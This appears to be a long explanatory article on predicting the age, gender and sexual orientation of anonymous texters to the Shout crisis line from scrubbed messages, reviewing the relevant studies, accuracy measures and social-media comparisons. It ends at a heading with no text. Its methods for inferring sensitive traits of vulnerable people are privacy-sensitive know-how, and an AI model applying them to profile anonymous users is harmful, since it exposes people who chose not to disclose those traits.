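# Inferring gender, sexual orientation and age from anonymised text messages, and why accuracy figures from social media do not carry over

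## Crisis text lines and the demographic data they lack

A crisis text line lets people in distress exchange text messages with a trained volunteer. Crisis Text Line runs one in the United States. Shout, the British service modelled on it, belongs to the charity Mental Health Innovations and opened to the public in May 2019 after a year-long pilot. Texters, as these services call the people who contact them, stay anonymous, which makes it easier for some of them to write in but limits what the charity knows about them. According to Imperial College London's *Help is just a text away* (2024), Shout has no background information about texters before they write, and afterwards has only what they choose to share.

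The words of the messages may still hold clues to a texter's age, gender or sexual orientation, and researchers have trained software to use them. Predicting a personal characteristic that someone has not supplied for that purpose is called attribute inference, and the field that predicts writers' characteristics from their texts is called author profiling. Two works apply these methods to Shout. In *DeepHelp*, a master's thesis finished at Imperial College London in September 2020, Cahn (2021) predicted texters' age, gender and sexual orientation, among many other things. In *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale*, Liu, Peach and colleagues (2021) drew on the same body of conversations and tried to identify texters who were 13 or under, had an autism diagnosis or had a non-binary gender.

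### How a Shout conversation works

A texter begins by sending the word "SHOUT", or a partner organisation's keyword, to a five-digit number. An automatic reply asks what the trouble is and gives the terms of the service. (Texters now receive four automated messages before a person joins, according to Shout's website.) Shout uses these early messages to decide who needs an answer fastest. A volunteer then guides the conversation through five stages in a set order: building rapport, exploring the problem, identifying a goal, finding next steps and closing. Most conversations last 45 to 60 minutes.

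According to Shout's *FAQ*, the volunteer types at a computer, through a platform that hides the texter's phone number. Clinical supervisors, who have a master's degree in a relevant field or equivalent experience, oversee every conversation. They can advise the volunteer during a conversation, or take it over when the risk of suicide is high.

After nearly every conversation, the volunteer completes a short questionnaire, ticking the issues that came up and recording any suicide risk. It has no questions about who the texter was. Those are in the texter survey, an optional questionnaire that Shout sends to the texter by link. Its 25 or so questions cover whether the conversation helped and how the texter has been feeling, and then age, gender, sexual orientation, race, disability and military service. Texters can answer in any order and skip any question.

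Shout asks each texter the demographic questions only once, so Cahn copied a texter's answers to every other conversation from the same phone number. This is sensible, but it assumes that each number belongs to one person, which would not be true of a shared family phone.

### The conversations and the missing answers

Both studies used the 271,445 conversations that Shout recorded between 12 February 2018 and 3 April 2020. These contain 10,809,178 messages, or about 40 per conversation. More than half of that period falls in the pilot, and some of the early conversations are tests by Shout's own staff. Before research began, the charity removed names, phone numbers, addresses and similar identifiers from the messages.

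The researchers then excluded very short and very long conversations, keeping 68.4% of the total. Nearly all the excluded conversations were short. Shout's staff told Cahn that some texters only want to check that the service is real and free, some want to get one thing off their chest and leave, and some may have fallen asleep before a volunteer reached them. A figure for "all texters" based only on the remaining conversations would leave these people out.

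The larger gap is in the survey. By Cahn's count, texters answered its first question after about 10.24% of conversations. Liu and colleagues give 13.75%, which they describe in one place as the share of texters who completed the survey at least once and in another as the share of conversations with a completed survey. Those are different quantities because one person can text many times, so there is little point in reconciling the two studies exactly. On either count, well over eight in ten conversations had no completed survey.

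Among the people who answered, 79.5% were women or girls and 15.8% were men or boys. On sexual orientation, 65.5% chose heterosexual or straight, 18.7% bisexual or pansexual, and 7.4% gay or lesbian. Almost two thirds (64.9%) were between 14 and 24.

More recent data have the same gap. Imperial College London's *Part 6*, the data appendix to a later report on Shout, covers almost three and a half million conversations up to December 2025. Shout had the texter's age for an estimated 32% of them and the region for less than 19%. In the United States, the response rate to the equivalent survey has fallen. About 21% of texters completed it in 2023, according to Crisis Text Line's *White Texters 2023 Mental Health Insights*, and its *2025 National Mental Health Insights* (2026) puts the rate at about 13%.

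### Why the charity wanted the answers

Even with a low response rate, more than 20,000 surveys from a random tenth of texters would describe the rest very well. But some groups answer surveys more often than others, and the resulting distortion, called participation bias, can be large. Cahn cites an opt-in study which estimated that 39.9% of Wikipedia's American readers were women, while a slightly later survey with a more representative method found an even split. Such findings do not establish the direction of the bias among people in a mental health crisis who receive a questionnaire by text message.

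Shout could not use the usual ways of checking whether survey respondents represent all its texters. One is to compare respondents with a population whose make-up is already on record, but no such record exists for Shout's texters. Another is to run a second survey and chase people until most of them reply, which an anonymous service cannot do. The charity's data team still warns, in *Listening to Shout user feedback at scale* (Piwek, 2026), that satisfied texters might be more likely to leave feedback.

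Cahn hoped that better figures would guide outreach to groups that text less, and would help Shout recruit volunteers who resemble its texters. Liu and colleagues add that the charity could give volunteers more specific guidance, or find partner charities for particular groups. Relying on the survey alone could misinform these decisions. In 2022, 97% of respondents had English as their main language, against 91% of the population, and Imperial College London took this as a sign that Shout may under-represent people who mainly speak another language. That may be so, but people who are less at ease in English may also be less inclined to fill in a questionnaire, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations. The same doubt applies to the 41% of texters who identified as LGBTQ+ in 2023/24, compared with an estimated 3% across England and Wales. That difference may reflect both who uses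 Shout and who answers the survey.

Shout accepts texters of any age, and Liu and colleagues chose "13 or under" as a category because the charity has safeguarding duties towards children. A volunteer who suspects that a texter is a child may ask, but some children will not give that impression. Among texters of known age, Imperial College London estimates that 9% were 13 or under in 2025, up from 4% in 2018. Their share of conversations is higher, between 11% and 15%, because they text more often than average. A claim about how many of Shout's users are children therefore needs to specify whether it counts texters or conversations.

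### Labelling one person and estimating the whole

Software that predicts survey answers could be used to label individual texters or to estimate the make-up of all texters. Cahn suggests that predicting a texter's age during a conversation could help the volunteer offer suitable resources. Estimating the make-up of all texters, such as the share of conversations that involve someone under 18, does not require acting on any single prediction. Such estimates were the immediate aim of both studies, but both also mention uses that would depend on individual labels.

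These purposes need different evidence. Before a volunteer relies on a label, someone has to show how often such labels are right, how many of the relevant people the software misses, and whether it performs as well on half a conversation as on a whole one. A texter may not mention an age until near the end, so Cahn expected a live version to be less accurate.

An estimate of the demographics of all texters can be accurate even if many individual predictions are wrong. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and an analyst who knows the error rates can correct for the rest. But the estimate depends on the error rates being the same for people who answered the survey and people who did not. That is hard to check because there are no survey answers from the second group to compare with the predictions.

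Liu and colleagues propose searching old conversations for those written by children, as a resource for research. This counts as labelling because, although nobody would use the labels to make decisions about individual texters, the quality of the collection would depend on each conversation being labelled correctly.

### How to read the accuracy figures

A classifier is software that sorts cases into categories. It learns from examples already marked with the right answer, called the training label. For demographic predictions on Shout's data, the training label is the texter's survey answer. The developers keep some labelled cases, called the test set, out of the training and compare the classifier's predictions for them with the true answers.

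In an invented test set of 1,000 people, 100 have some attribute. A classifier flags 150 people, 60 of them correctly and 90 wrongly. It misses the other 40 people who have the attribute and correctly leaves 810 unflagged.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group that has the attribute | 100 of 1,000 = 10% |
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that are right | 870 of 1,000 = 87% |
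| Majority baseline | Accuracy from giving the commonest answer every time | 900 of 1,000 = 90% |
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the attribute whom the classifier flags | 60 of 100 = 60% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the attribute whom it leaves unflagged | 810 of 900 = 90% |
| Precision | Share of flagged people who have the attribute | 60 of 150 = 40% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 75% |
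| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | Correlation between predicted and true labels | about 0.42 |

An accuracy of 87% is below the majority baseline of 90%, which a program would score by answering "no" for everybody. Yet the classifier has clearly learned something, since 40% of the people it flags have the attribute, four times the base rate. Accuracy does not show this because the 900 people without the attribute make up most of the total.

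Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight. The program that always answers "no" has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Liu and colleagues report a "weighted accuracy", which they define as accuracy averaged over the classes, so it should be the same as balanced accuracy.

The MCC uses all four counts at once. Multiply the two kinds of right answer together, subtract the product of the two kinds of wrong answer, and divide by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

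(60 × 810 − 90 × 40) / √(150 × 850 × 100 × 900) ≈ 0.42

The numbers under the square root are the counts of people flagged, not flagged, with the attribute and without it. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Cahn compared models by MCC because many of the survey answers are lopsided in the same way as the example.

Most classifiers give each person a score, and the developer picks a cut-off above which people are flagged. A lower cut-off catches more of the people who have the attribute but also produces more false alarms. The AUC ("area under the curve") is calculated from the scores without choosing a cut-off, so the four counts are not enough to work it out. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the attribute has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The example contains 100 × 900 =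 90,000 such pairs. If the person with the attribute had the higher score in 76,500 of them, the AUC would be 0.85.

The same invented classifier could be useful for estimating how many people have the attribute, even though it would be unreliable for identifying them individually. A volunteer who trusted its flags would be wrong about six in ten flagged people. An analyst who merely counted the flags would report 15% when the true figure is 10%, but could correct the estimate by knowing that the classifier flags 60% of people with the attribute and 10% of those without. If none of the 1,000 people had the attribute, there would be 100 flags. Each person who has it adds half a flag on average, so the 50 extra flags imply that 100 people have it, which is correct. This correction works only if both rates hold for the people being counted.

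Cahn called the task "survey extrapolation", which meant learning from conversations that had survey answers in order to infer the answers for those that didn't. For gender, the literature looked encouraging. Studies of social media users had an average accuracy of 83%, though many could draw on names, profiles or pictures. Shout's scrubbed messages limited the task to text-only prediction, which uses the words of messages but no names, profiles, pictures, contacts or outside records. It was an open question whether this could extend the survey answers well enough for either purpose.

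## What anonymised messages still reveal, and how a classifier learns from it

### What scrubbing takes out

Liu and colleagues report that Mental Health Innovations scrubs names and other identifiers from Shout's messages by comparing the messages with a curated word list. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* reports that SafeUT, a crisis text service with users in Utah, Idaho and Nevada, also scrubs its messages before analysis.

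A word list meant to remove names can also delete ordinary words, and it can miss names that are misspelt. If it includes the names Will and Mark, it could strip the verbs from "I will fail if they mark it today". Cahn spent much time helping the charity improve its scrubbing, and any identifier that still got through went to the responsible staff for manual removal. Deleting ordinary words removes some of the evidence a classifier could use. So does deliberately removing first names, which Cahn says makes race and gender significantly harder to predict. Cahn accepts that loss to protect texters.

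Anonymising text messages removes names, phone numbers and addresses, but it leaves most of what texters say about themselves. A message such as "I'm 15" stays in the data.

### Statements, circumstances and style

The clues that survive scrubbing fall into three groups: direct statements, circumstances and style. (The example messages here are invented.)

Direct statements include "I'm 15", "I got my autism diagnosis last year" and "I'm gay and my parents don't know". A person reading the conversation could answer the survey question for the texter without using statistics. Software can still get it wrong, because "my sister's 15" and "I was 15 when it started" contain the same number as "I'm 15", but neither states the texter's current age.

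Circumstances are facts about a texter's life that make a particular age, gender or sexual orientation more likely. "I've got double maths tomorrow and I can't face it" suggests a teenager, though a maths teacher could have written it. "My husband's asleep upstairs" suggests an adult, and more often a woman than a man. Sexual orientation is harder to infer, because a partner's gender helps only if the texter's own gender is known, and even then it cannot distinguish a bisexual person from a straight or gay one. This problem is not rare, since bisexual and pansexual people were the largest group after heterosexual people in Shout's survey.

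Style covers how people write, regardless of topic. Cahn found that texters who gave their age as under 18 were more likely to use "ik", "idk", "ye", "tho" and "rlly". The association is statistically significant, but with this many conversations even a weak one would be, and many adults also write "idk". Such clues also go out of date, because someone who typed "rlly" at 16 in 2019 is now in their twenties and may still type it.

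### From a conversation to a prediction

Before software can learn from the conversations that have survey answers, it needs their text as numbers, and the simplest approach is to count words. Cahn weighted the counts with a scheme called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which favours words that appear in few conversations. In its basic form:

weight = uses in this conversation × ln(all conversations ÷ conversations containing the word)

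Suppose that, out of 1,000 conversations, 300 contain "school" and 20 contain "lesson". If a texter uses each word three times in one conversation, "school" gets a weight of 3 × ln(1,000/300) ≈ 3.6 and "lesson" gets 3 × ln(1,000/20) ≈ 11.7. The rarer word gets more weight because it better distinguishes this conversation from the others.

Cahn dropped words found in more than 40% of conversations, because they distinguish hardly anybody. Words that texters or volunteers used in fewer than 1% of conversations were also dropped, because a rare word can look predictive by chance. This is a sensible precaution, but it also discards rare words that are highly revealing. Cahn then compressed the remaining weights to 1,000 numbers per conversation and trained a random forest, a collection of small decision trees that vote on the answer.

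Word counts ignore order, so they are almost identical for "I'm 40 and my son is 13" and "I'm 13 and my dad is 40", although a parent wrote the first and a child wrote the second. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, represents each word using the words around it, so it may be able to tell the two messages apart.

Both Shout studies started with transformers that other researchers had trained on general text, and trained them further in two stages. In the first stage, the software hid some of the words in Shout's conversations and the model had to guess them. This requires no survey answers, so conversations without a survey could be used too. In the second stage, the researchers adjusted the model until its output matched the survey answers as closely as possible.

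Cahn's model learned something about style from the first stage alone. In a few trials, Cahn changed a message's author label from texter to volunteer and had the model fill in hidden words. Its guesses tended to make the message sound more professional while keeping most of the content.

Many conversations were too long for the standard transformers of the time, which could handle about 512 words or word fragments at once. Of the conversations that Liu and colleagues processed, 82% were longer than that. They used Longformer, a variant that saves computation by relating most words only to nearby words, and allowed up to 2,048 words. Cahn instead cut each conversation into overlapping pieces, ran the model on each and combined the results.

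How the pieces are combined could matter when a texter mentions a fact only once. Cahn's simplest method averaged the predictions from all the pieces, so one piece containing "I'm 15" might be outweighed by four with no clue to age. The most elaborate method passed the output from every piece through a second, small transformer, which could give the informative piece more weight. It predicted age only slightly better than averaging did.

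One of Cahn's neural networks had to produce 489 outputs at once, covering the texter survey, the volunteer's questionnaire and other records. Its training labels included ages that a simple text search had pulled from messages such as "I'm 25". Cahn added these labels to push the model to give weight to explicit statements of age, but kept them separate from the survey answers because they seemed less reliable. Volunteers are more likely to ask young texters their age, and a texter who worries about how the answer will be received may not tell the truth.

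### The volunteer's half of the conversation

In both studies, the model received the whole exchange, including the volunteer's messages and the automated ones, with a marker showing who wrote each. The predictions are therefore not based on the texter's writing alone.

Volunteers' messages can reveal their impressions of the people they talk to. If a texter seems young, a volunteer may ask their age, suggest talking to a teacher or use simpler words. A model could learn to associate these messages with young texters, in which case it would be repeating the volunteer's judgement.

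Including volunteers' messages does no harm when estimating how many texters are children, as long as volunteers behave the same way in conversations with and without a survey. It matters more for a tool meant to tell volunteers a texter's age, because some of the tool's apparent accuracy would come from what volunteers had already worked out. It also matters for any broader claim that people's writing reveals their age or gender. Measuring the volunteers' contribution would require training and testing the same model on texters' messages alone, and neither evaluation includes this comparison.

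### The words behind the predictions

Liu and colleagues examined their demographic models with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). The tool repeatedly removes words from a text, records how the prediction changes, and ranks the words by their effect.

For texters aged 13 or under, the influential words included numbers up to 13, which Liu and colleagues think were probably replies to volunteers who had asked the texter's age. Words about school, such as "lesson" and "bullying", also ranked highly, as did words for friends and parents. For autism, the influential words included "autistic", "autism" and "aspergers", but also "adhd" and "dysphoria". Liu and colleagues suggest that people with these conditions may express themselves in similar ways, or that autistic texters are more likely to have other diagnoses.

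The words "transgender" and "trans" were prominent in predicting non-binary gender. The researchers' non-binary category included anyone who had identified as agender, genderqueer, trans female or trans male. Many trans women and trans men do not regard themselves as non-binary, so the prominence of "trans" partly reflects how the researchers defined the category. Other influential words were "autism", "gonna", "yeah" and "like", the last three of which have no obvious link to gender.

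All three groups of clues appear in these results. The ages and diagnoses look like direct statements, the school words reflect circumstances, and "gonna" is a matter of style. But LIME ranks single words, so a high rank for "13" does not establish that the texter wrote "I'm 13". Liu and colleagues present their findings as word clouds, which also don't show how many correct predictions depended on direct statements and how many on subtler clues.

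That proportion affects what an accuracy figure means. If 70 of the 100 children in a test set give their age at some point, a model that finds all 70 and nine of the other 30 has a sensitivity of 79%. Among the children who never mention their age, its sensitivity is only 30%. A charity that wanted to find children whom volunteers had overlooked would need the second figure, because volunteers can already identify children who state their age.

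### Extraction and inference

Software can also simply collect what people disclose, which is extraction rather than inference. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, used a language model for extraction in a study of 75,777 WhatsApp conversations with an Indian crisis helpline run by the Vandrevala Foundation. They mainly studied clients who suspected that the counsellor was a machine, but they also wanted each client's age and gender. They told the model to record these only if the client stated them or the context made them clear, to leave the field blank otherwise, and not to guess from tone, style or name.

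The model recorded an age for 24,635 conversations (33%) and a gender for 19,420 (26%), and left the rest blank. It may have missed or misread some disclosures. The researchers checked its output against human annotators for clients' concerns and attitudes, among other things, but report no such check for age or gender.

Extraction and inference are not fully distinct, because "clear from context" leaves room for judgement. For example, a client who writes "my husband" has not stated their own gender. But the two approaches treat missing information differently. The Shout classifiers could not leave a field blank, so they gave an answer for every conversation, including those with hardly any evidence.

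Extraction does not remove participation bias. Of the clients whose gender the model recorded, 71% were female, but as with Shout's survey, this figure may partly reflect who discloses their gender rather than who uses the service.

### How often people say it themselves

How much a classifier can gain from disclosures depends on how common they are, and the rates vary enormously between settings.

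| Setting | What was counted | Age given | Gender given |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crisis text line, child-abuse reports | 244 conversations | 88% | rarely |
| Patient forums | 300 members, across all their posts | 44% | 48% |
| Indian crisis helpline | 75,777 conversations | 33% | 26% |
| COVID-19 support forum | 2,331 posts | 14% | 6% |

The highest figure comes from *Child Maltreatment Disclosure to a Text Messaging–Based Crisis Service* (Schwab-Reese, Kanuri and Cash, 2019), which analysed 244 conversations that had led a Crisis Text Line counsellor to report suspected abuse to the authorities. The texter's specific age came up in 215 of them, and in the other 29 it was still clear that the texter was a minor. This is close to a best case, because counsellors had to establish that the texter was a child and could make a report only if the texter gave identifying details such as a name and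 address, so the sample excludes children who withheld them. Even in these conversations, counsellors and texters rarely discussed gender explicitly.

The forum figures come from *Beyond Social Media Analytics*, in which Bandaragoda (2020) developed software to extract age and gender from online support groups for patients. Readers went through the posts of 300 members by hand and found an age for 131 and a gender for 144. Among 79,829 members with at least five posts each, the software produced an age for 60.3%, a gender for 56.0% and both for 42.0%. In the hand-checked sample, 22% of the ages it produced were wrong, often because it had picked up somebody else's age or the member's age at an earlier time. These members had also written an average of about 56 posts each, which gave them many more chances to mention their age than a texter has in an hour.

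A single post offers even fewer chances to disclose age or gender. In *Effects of Online Self-Disclosure on Social Feedback During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), 334 of 2,331 posts asking for support included an age and 140 included a gender. People who wanted emotional support, with or without information, gave their age more often than those who wanted only information. Mental distress may also be associated with disclosing age on Twitter. In *Fusing Visual, Textual and Connectivity Clues for Studying Mental Health* (2019), 20.6% of users who were probably depressed put their age in their profile, compared with 5.0% of others (239 of 4,789). Shout's texters, however, have no profile in which to describe themselves.

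People also mention their age or gender when they think it will get them a better answer. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of ChatGPT logs, users regularly gave their age, gender or job as background to a question about health or fitness. Someone texting a crisis line about a panic attack has less reason to mention these details unless the volunteer asks. Because volunteers ask texters who seem young their age, "13 or under" is probably one of the easiest categories to predict. Volunteers have no similar routine for asking about gender or sexual orientation.

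### What is left without the disclosures

One way to measure inference separately is to delete the disclosures and see what a model can still predict. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, did this with the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used a language model to find and exclude messages in which people described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then had the same model predict each person's age group and gender from the remaining messages.

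The model still did better than always giving the most common answer, so useful clues remained in the messages, though some may have been disclosures that the filter missed. It identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella read a sample of its explanations for its answers and found that it associated technical topics with men and contemporary interests with youth. Women who asked about software and older people who kept up with technology were therefore likely to be misclassified.

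The Shout models learned from Shout's own survey answers, so they need not share these particular stereotypes. But once the disclosures are gone, any classifier has to rely on how people in a group typically write and what they typically write about, so it will tend to misjudge people who are not typical. It would also have much less text to work with at Shout. The ChatGPT users had sent more than 1,000 messages each on average, while a Shout conversation has about 40, including some from the volunteer and the automated system.

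## What the social-media studies used besides writing

Cesare, Grant and colleagues (2017), in *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?*, reviewed 91 studies that tried to infer the gender, age, race or ethnicity of bloggers and social media users. Their review is the source of the 83% average accuracy for gender that Cahn cites. Of the 91 studies, 71 predicted gender, and 53 of those reported accuracies, which ranged from 65% to 99%.

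That average includes no studies of text messages. Cesare and colleagues wanted to cover what people reveal on social media and blogs, so they excluded studies that drew on other digital data, such as mobile phone messages. Most of the studies they kept (57 of 91) used Twitter. The 83% is therefore not evidence of how accurately these traits can be inferred from private messages to a crisis volunteer.

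The studies also differed in the data they used. Of the 71 gender studies, about 39 (54.9%) used people's posts, 18 (25.3%) used profile information, and the other 14 used some combination of posts, profiles and network data. Cahn wrote that the data often included names, profile details, pictures and matches with public records, all of which are either unavailable or unethical to use for an anonymised service. This description is fair, since almost half of the gender studies went beyond posts or did not use them at all. But names and pictures do not account for the whole 83%, because slightly more than half of the studies relied on posts.

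Cesare and colleagues found that studies using profile information, with or without posts, had higher accuracy than studies using posts alone. The average for posts alone must therefore be below 83%, but they do not report that average.

Posts can also contain clues that a scrubbed text message lacks, such as hashtags, links and the names of other accounts. The hashtag "mufc", for Manchester United, was one of the three most typical of men among the Twitter users in *Gender Inference using Statistical Name Characteristics in Twitter* (Mueller and Stumme, 2016). Someone texting in a crisis could mention football too, but has less reason to.

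### What a name adds

The simplest way to use a name is to look it up. *Demographics in Social Media Data for Public Health Research* (2017) describes one version, which tidies up the name on a Twitter profile and compares it with US Social Security records to estimate how likely it is to belong to a man or a woman. Liu and Ruths, whose Twitter study is one of those in the 2017 review, used the 1990 US census instead. Mueller and Stumme give their formula:

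score = (men with the name − women with the name) ÷ (men with the name + women with the name)

A name that only men have scores 1, and a name that only women have scores −1. "John" scores 0.993. "Kim" scores −0.728, which means that about 86% of the Kims were women.

Inferring gender from a name works only if people give a recognisable one. About two thirds of American Twitter users did in the sample cited in *Demographics in Social Media Data for Public Health Research*. Liu and Ruths's users came from all over the world, and about two thirds of them had names with no census score. Some had names that are rare in America, and others used names like "Married To Bieber".

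Software can do better by also learning from the spelling of names, since women's names more often end in a vowel, for instance. Cesare and colleagues built their own classifier, which combined spelling patterns with record matching and reached 83% accuracy, equal to the average for the whole field, without using any posts. In *Predicting Twitter User Demographics from Names Alone*, Wood-Doughty and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on names and screen names, and their best accuracy for gender was 84%.

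To find out how much a name helps predict gender beyond a person's writing, researchers have to test the same people with and without it. *Discriminating Gender on Twitter* (Burger, Henderson and colleagues, 2011) did this with a collection of about 184,000 users. The table gives the results for the 18,380 users on whom the paper compared different inputs.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
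| None (answering "female" every time) | 54.9% |
| One tweet | 67.8% |
| Profile description | 71.2% |
| All of the user's collected tweets | 75.5% |
| Screen name (such as jsmith92) | 77.1% |
| Tweets and screen name | 81.4% |
| Tweets, screen name and description | 84.3% |
| Full name (such as John Smith) | 89.1% |
| All four | 92.0% |

A user's full name predicted their gender better than their tweets, screen name and description combined. Adding the name to those three cut errors from 15.7% of users to 8.0%. The researchers also tested their method on a further 18,424 users they had held back until the end, and accuracy hardly changed, at 74.5% from tweets alone and 91.8% from all four fields.

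Liu and Ruths found a smaller benefit. According to Cesare and colleagues, adding names raised their accuracy from 83% to 87%. Two things probably explain the difference. Most of Liu and Ruths's users had no name score, whereas Burger and colleagues trained their software on the letters in names, so it could also use unfamiliar names. Names also had less to add to Liu and Ruths's text, because they included only people who had posted at least 1,000 tweets, while Burger and colleagues had an average of 22 per user.

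Mueller and Stumme repeated Liu and Ruths's method on 6,942 of the same accounts, half belonging to men and half to women. For the 2,962 users with a clearly male or female name, the census alone gave the right gender 91.2% of the time. Nearly all of the other 3,980 had names that were not in the census, so the software had to rely on tweets and account statistics such as the ratio of friends to followers. It classified 81.4% of these 3,980 users correctly.

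That result is good evidence for the optimistic view, because it shows that software can often tell men from women without a usable name. But the software used more than words, and it had a great deal of writing from each person. A Shout conversation has about 40 messages, which is closer to the amount of text in Burger and colleagues' data. Using tweets alone, their software was right about 75% of the time.

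### Colours, photographs and contacts

Twitter used to let people choose the colours of their profile, including the background and the links. Cesare and colleagues describe a study by Alowibdi and others that predicted gender from five of these colours and was right 71.4% of the time. That is surprisingly high for something so trivial, although how far it beats guessing depends on the mix of men and women among the users.

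Photographs are more informative when they show the user's face, but many do not. In one study that Cesare and colleagues cite, the facial recognition service Face++ could detect a face for only 49% of 346,050 Twitter users. A newer review, *Methods and Annotated Data Sets Used to Predict the Gender and Age* (O'Connor, Golder and colleagues, 2024), covers 74 Twitter studies published since 2017. In one of them, researchers checked users' gender against LinkedIn profiles, electoral rolls, personal websites and other sources. Face++ gave the right gender for 87.7% of users with a usable photograph, but for only 44.8% of all users. A paper that reported only the first figure would leave out about half of the users, the ones who are hardest to classify.

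A person's contacts can reveal as much as their own account. Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, describe a study that predicted Twitter users' gender from the accounts they were connected to with 80.02% accuracy, compared with 79.50% from the users' own data. Another study reached 80% using only messages other people had sent the user. The usual explanation is that friends tend to resemble each other and talk about things they have in common.

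The Shout models could also learn from incoming messages, which came from volunteers. But the service assigns a volunteer who is a stranger to the texter, so there is no reason to expect the two to share a gender or interests.

Facebook studies could use even more information. Mueller and Stumme mention a study of New York users that reached up to 95.2% accuracy by combining names with relationship status, information about friends and the "interested in" field, where people state which gender they want to meet. Shout's conversations come with none of this information.

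### How the studies decided who was a man and who was a woman

An accuracy figure measures how often predictions match the labels, so it can be no more reliable than the labels themselves. Researchers had to find Twitter users' gender some other way because Twitter does not supply it.

Burger and colleagues took their gender labels from self-reports. Many Twitter users linked to a blog, and some blogging sites had users select their gender from a menu. The researchers used that selection to label the Twitter account. To check the labels, they read the Twitter descriptions of 1,000 users and found 150 with an obvious statement of gender, such as "mother to 3 boys". Of these users, 136 had also selected a gender on their blog, and the two agreed every time. This is reassuring, although the researchers point out that people who misstate their gender may do so in both places. The gain from names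 in their table is also more believable because the labels did not come from the names.

Liu and Ruths showed each of 50,000 users' profile pictures to three paid online workers and kept a user only if all three chose "male" or all three chose "female". This left 12,681 people, about a quarter. Many of the rest were presumably companies with a logo or people who used a picture of a pet. But the rule also removed anyone whose gender was unclear from the picture, and if those people also write in less typical ways, the remaining users were easier to classify than Twitter users in general. Researchers still label users by hand. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) used four trained annotators to label 263 users and dropped those whose age was uncertain or missing.

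Some methods select for stereotypes more directly. *Gender and Variation in Social Media* (2012) criticises an earlier study that found its Twitter users through their connections to sororities, fraternities and hygiene products. Women with ties to a sorority may well write differently from women in general, and a classifier that can identify them may do much worse on everyone else.

Researchers can also take labels from users' names, which is a serious problem if the classifier uses names too. Suppose a name list gives the wrong gender for 100 of 1,000 users, and researchers treat the list as the truth. A program that merely repeats the list will score 100%, although it is right about only 900 users. Now suppose a second program reads only the posts and is right about 75% of users, whether or not the list is right about them. It will agree with the list on 675 of the 900 correct labels and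 on 25 of the 100 wrong ones, where it makes the same mistake as the list, so its measured accuracy is 70%. The labels overstate the first program's accuracy and understate the second's, so a real gap of 15 percentage points looks like 30.

Vicente and colleagues reported the highest accuracy in O'Connor and colleagues' review, 93% for English and 97% for Portuguese, with a system that combined names, descriptions, tweets and profile pictures. The review lists their study among three that used people's names to label their gender. Some of the system's accuracy may therefore come from recovering those labels, and the reported figures don't show how much. One study avoided this problem by comparing the predictions of Demographer, a tool that infers gender from names, with users' answers to a questionnaire. The tool's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1,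 was 0.87 for women and 0.77 for men.

Testing against self-reports can also be circular. *Protecting historically marginalized groups or targeted marketing?*, a study of people who replied to a cigar brand on Twitter, used a model called M3 that reads bios, user names and profile pictures. The researchers tested it on 3,000 users who had disclosed their sex, and it was right for 91.5%. If those users had disclosed their sex in their bios, M3's input may have included the answer. People who don't describe themselves as a "proud dad" or "boy mom" would be harder to classify.

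Predicted labels sometimes end up in other researchers' data. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021) examined two depression datasets whose gender labels came from an older prediction model. To check and improve those labels, the researchers used predictions from a new model, which they trained on Burger and colleagues' data. They warn that errors at this stage could distort their conclusions about bias. Someone who saw only the finished dataset might assume that people had reported their own gender.

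If a classifier sees only text, labels based on names or photographs do not make its result circular, but errors in those labels still affect its score. This applies even to the text-only track of PAN, an annual author-profiling competition. *Gender Identification in Twitter using N-grams and LSA* (2018) reports that in 2018 the organisers had labelled people by their names, photographs and descriptions.

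The Shout studies have more reliable labels than most of the Twitter research, because the labels are texters' own answers to a direct question. The survey also lets people choose something other than male or female, which 4.6% did. Of the 44 studies in O'Connor and colleagues' review that developed their own method for inferring gender, 41 used only those two categories.

### Newer reviews and newer methods

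A later review by Hinds and Joinson found 134 papers that predicted gender from social media. Of these, 123 used language, 30 used images, 13 used names, eight used network data and four used colours, with some using several. Names look much less common here than Cahn's remark suggests. However, 105 of the 241 gender papers in the whole review came from the PAN competition, whose organisers supply texts to all entrants, and this pushes up the count for language.

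O'Connor and colleagues report accuracies for gender from 51% to 97%. Among the studies that developed their own method, the two with the highest figures, 97% and 94%, both combined several kinds of information, which fits the earlier finding that profiles help. The pattern is weak among the studies with lower figures. Two that combined profiles with English tweets reached only 68%, while some that used only tweets, either in Arabic dialects or in a mix of Hindi and English, reached about 90%. Grammar often reveals the speaker's gender in Arabic and Hindi but rarely in English, so the results for those tweets are little guide to what is possible with Shout's messages.

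O'Connor and colleagues caution that the results are not comparable, because each team used its own data and measures. This is a good reason to give Burger and colleagues' table more weight than any average across studies. Every row of the table covers the same users, so differences between datasets cannot explain the gap between tweets and names. The table is from 2011 and its software is obsolete, so a modern model would probably infer more from the tweets.

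Researchers still use names when they can get them. *Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* (2025) assigned a gender to nearly 2.9 million Twitter users from their names, using a classifier that combines 36 collections of names from more than 150 countries.

Language models can read posts far better than the software of 2011 could, but they also benefit from a profile. *Polarization by Default* (2026) used two small language models to infer the demographics of 279 Twitter authors from their bios and recent posts, and accepted an answer only if both models gave it. The models agreed with each other 79% of the time when they had the bios and 70% when they didn't. Those figures don't measure accuracy, because two models can make the same mistake. The study did not attempt the inference for Reddit or Bluesky because it had no comparable bios from those sites.

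## How accurately gender is predicted from text alone

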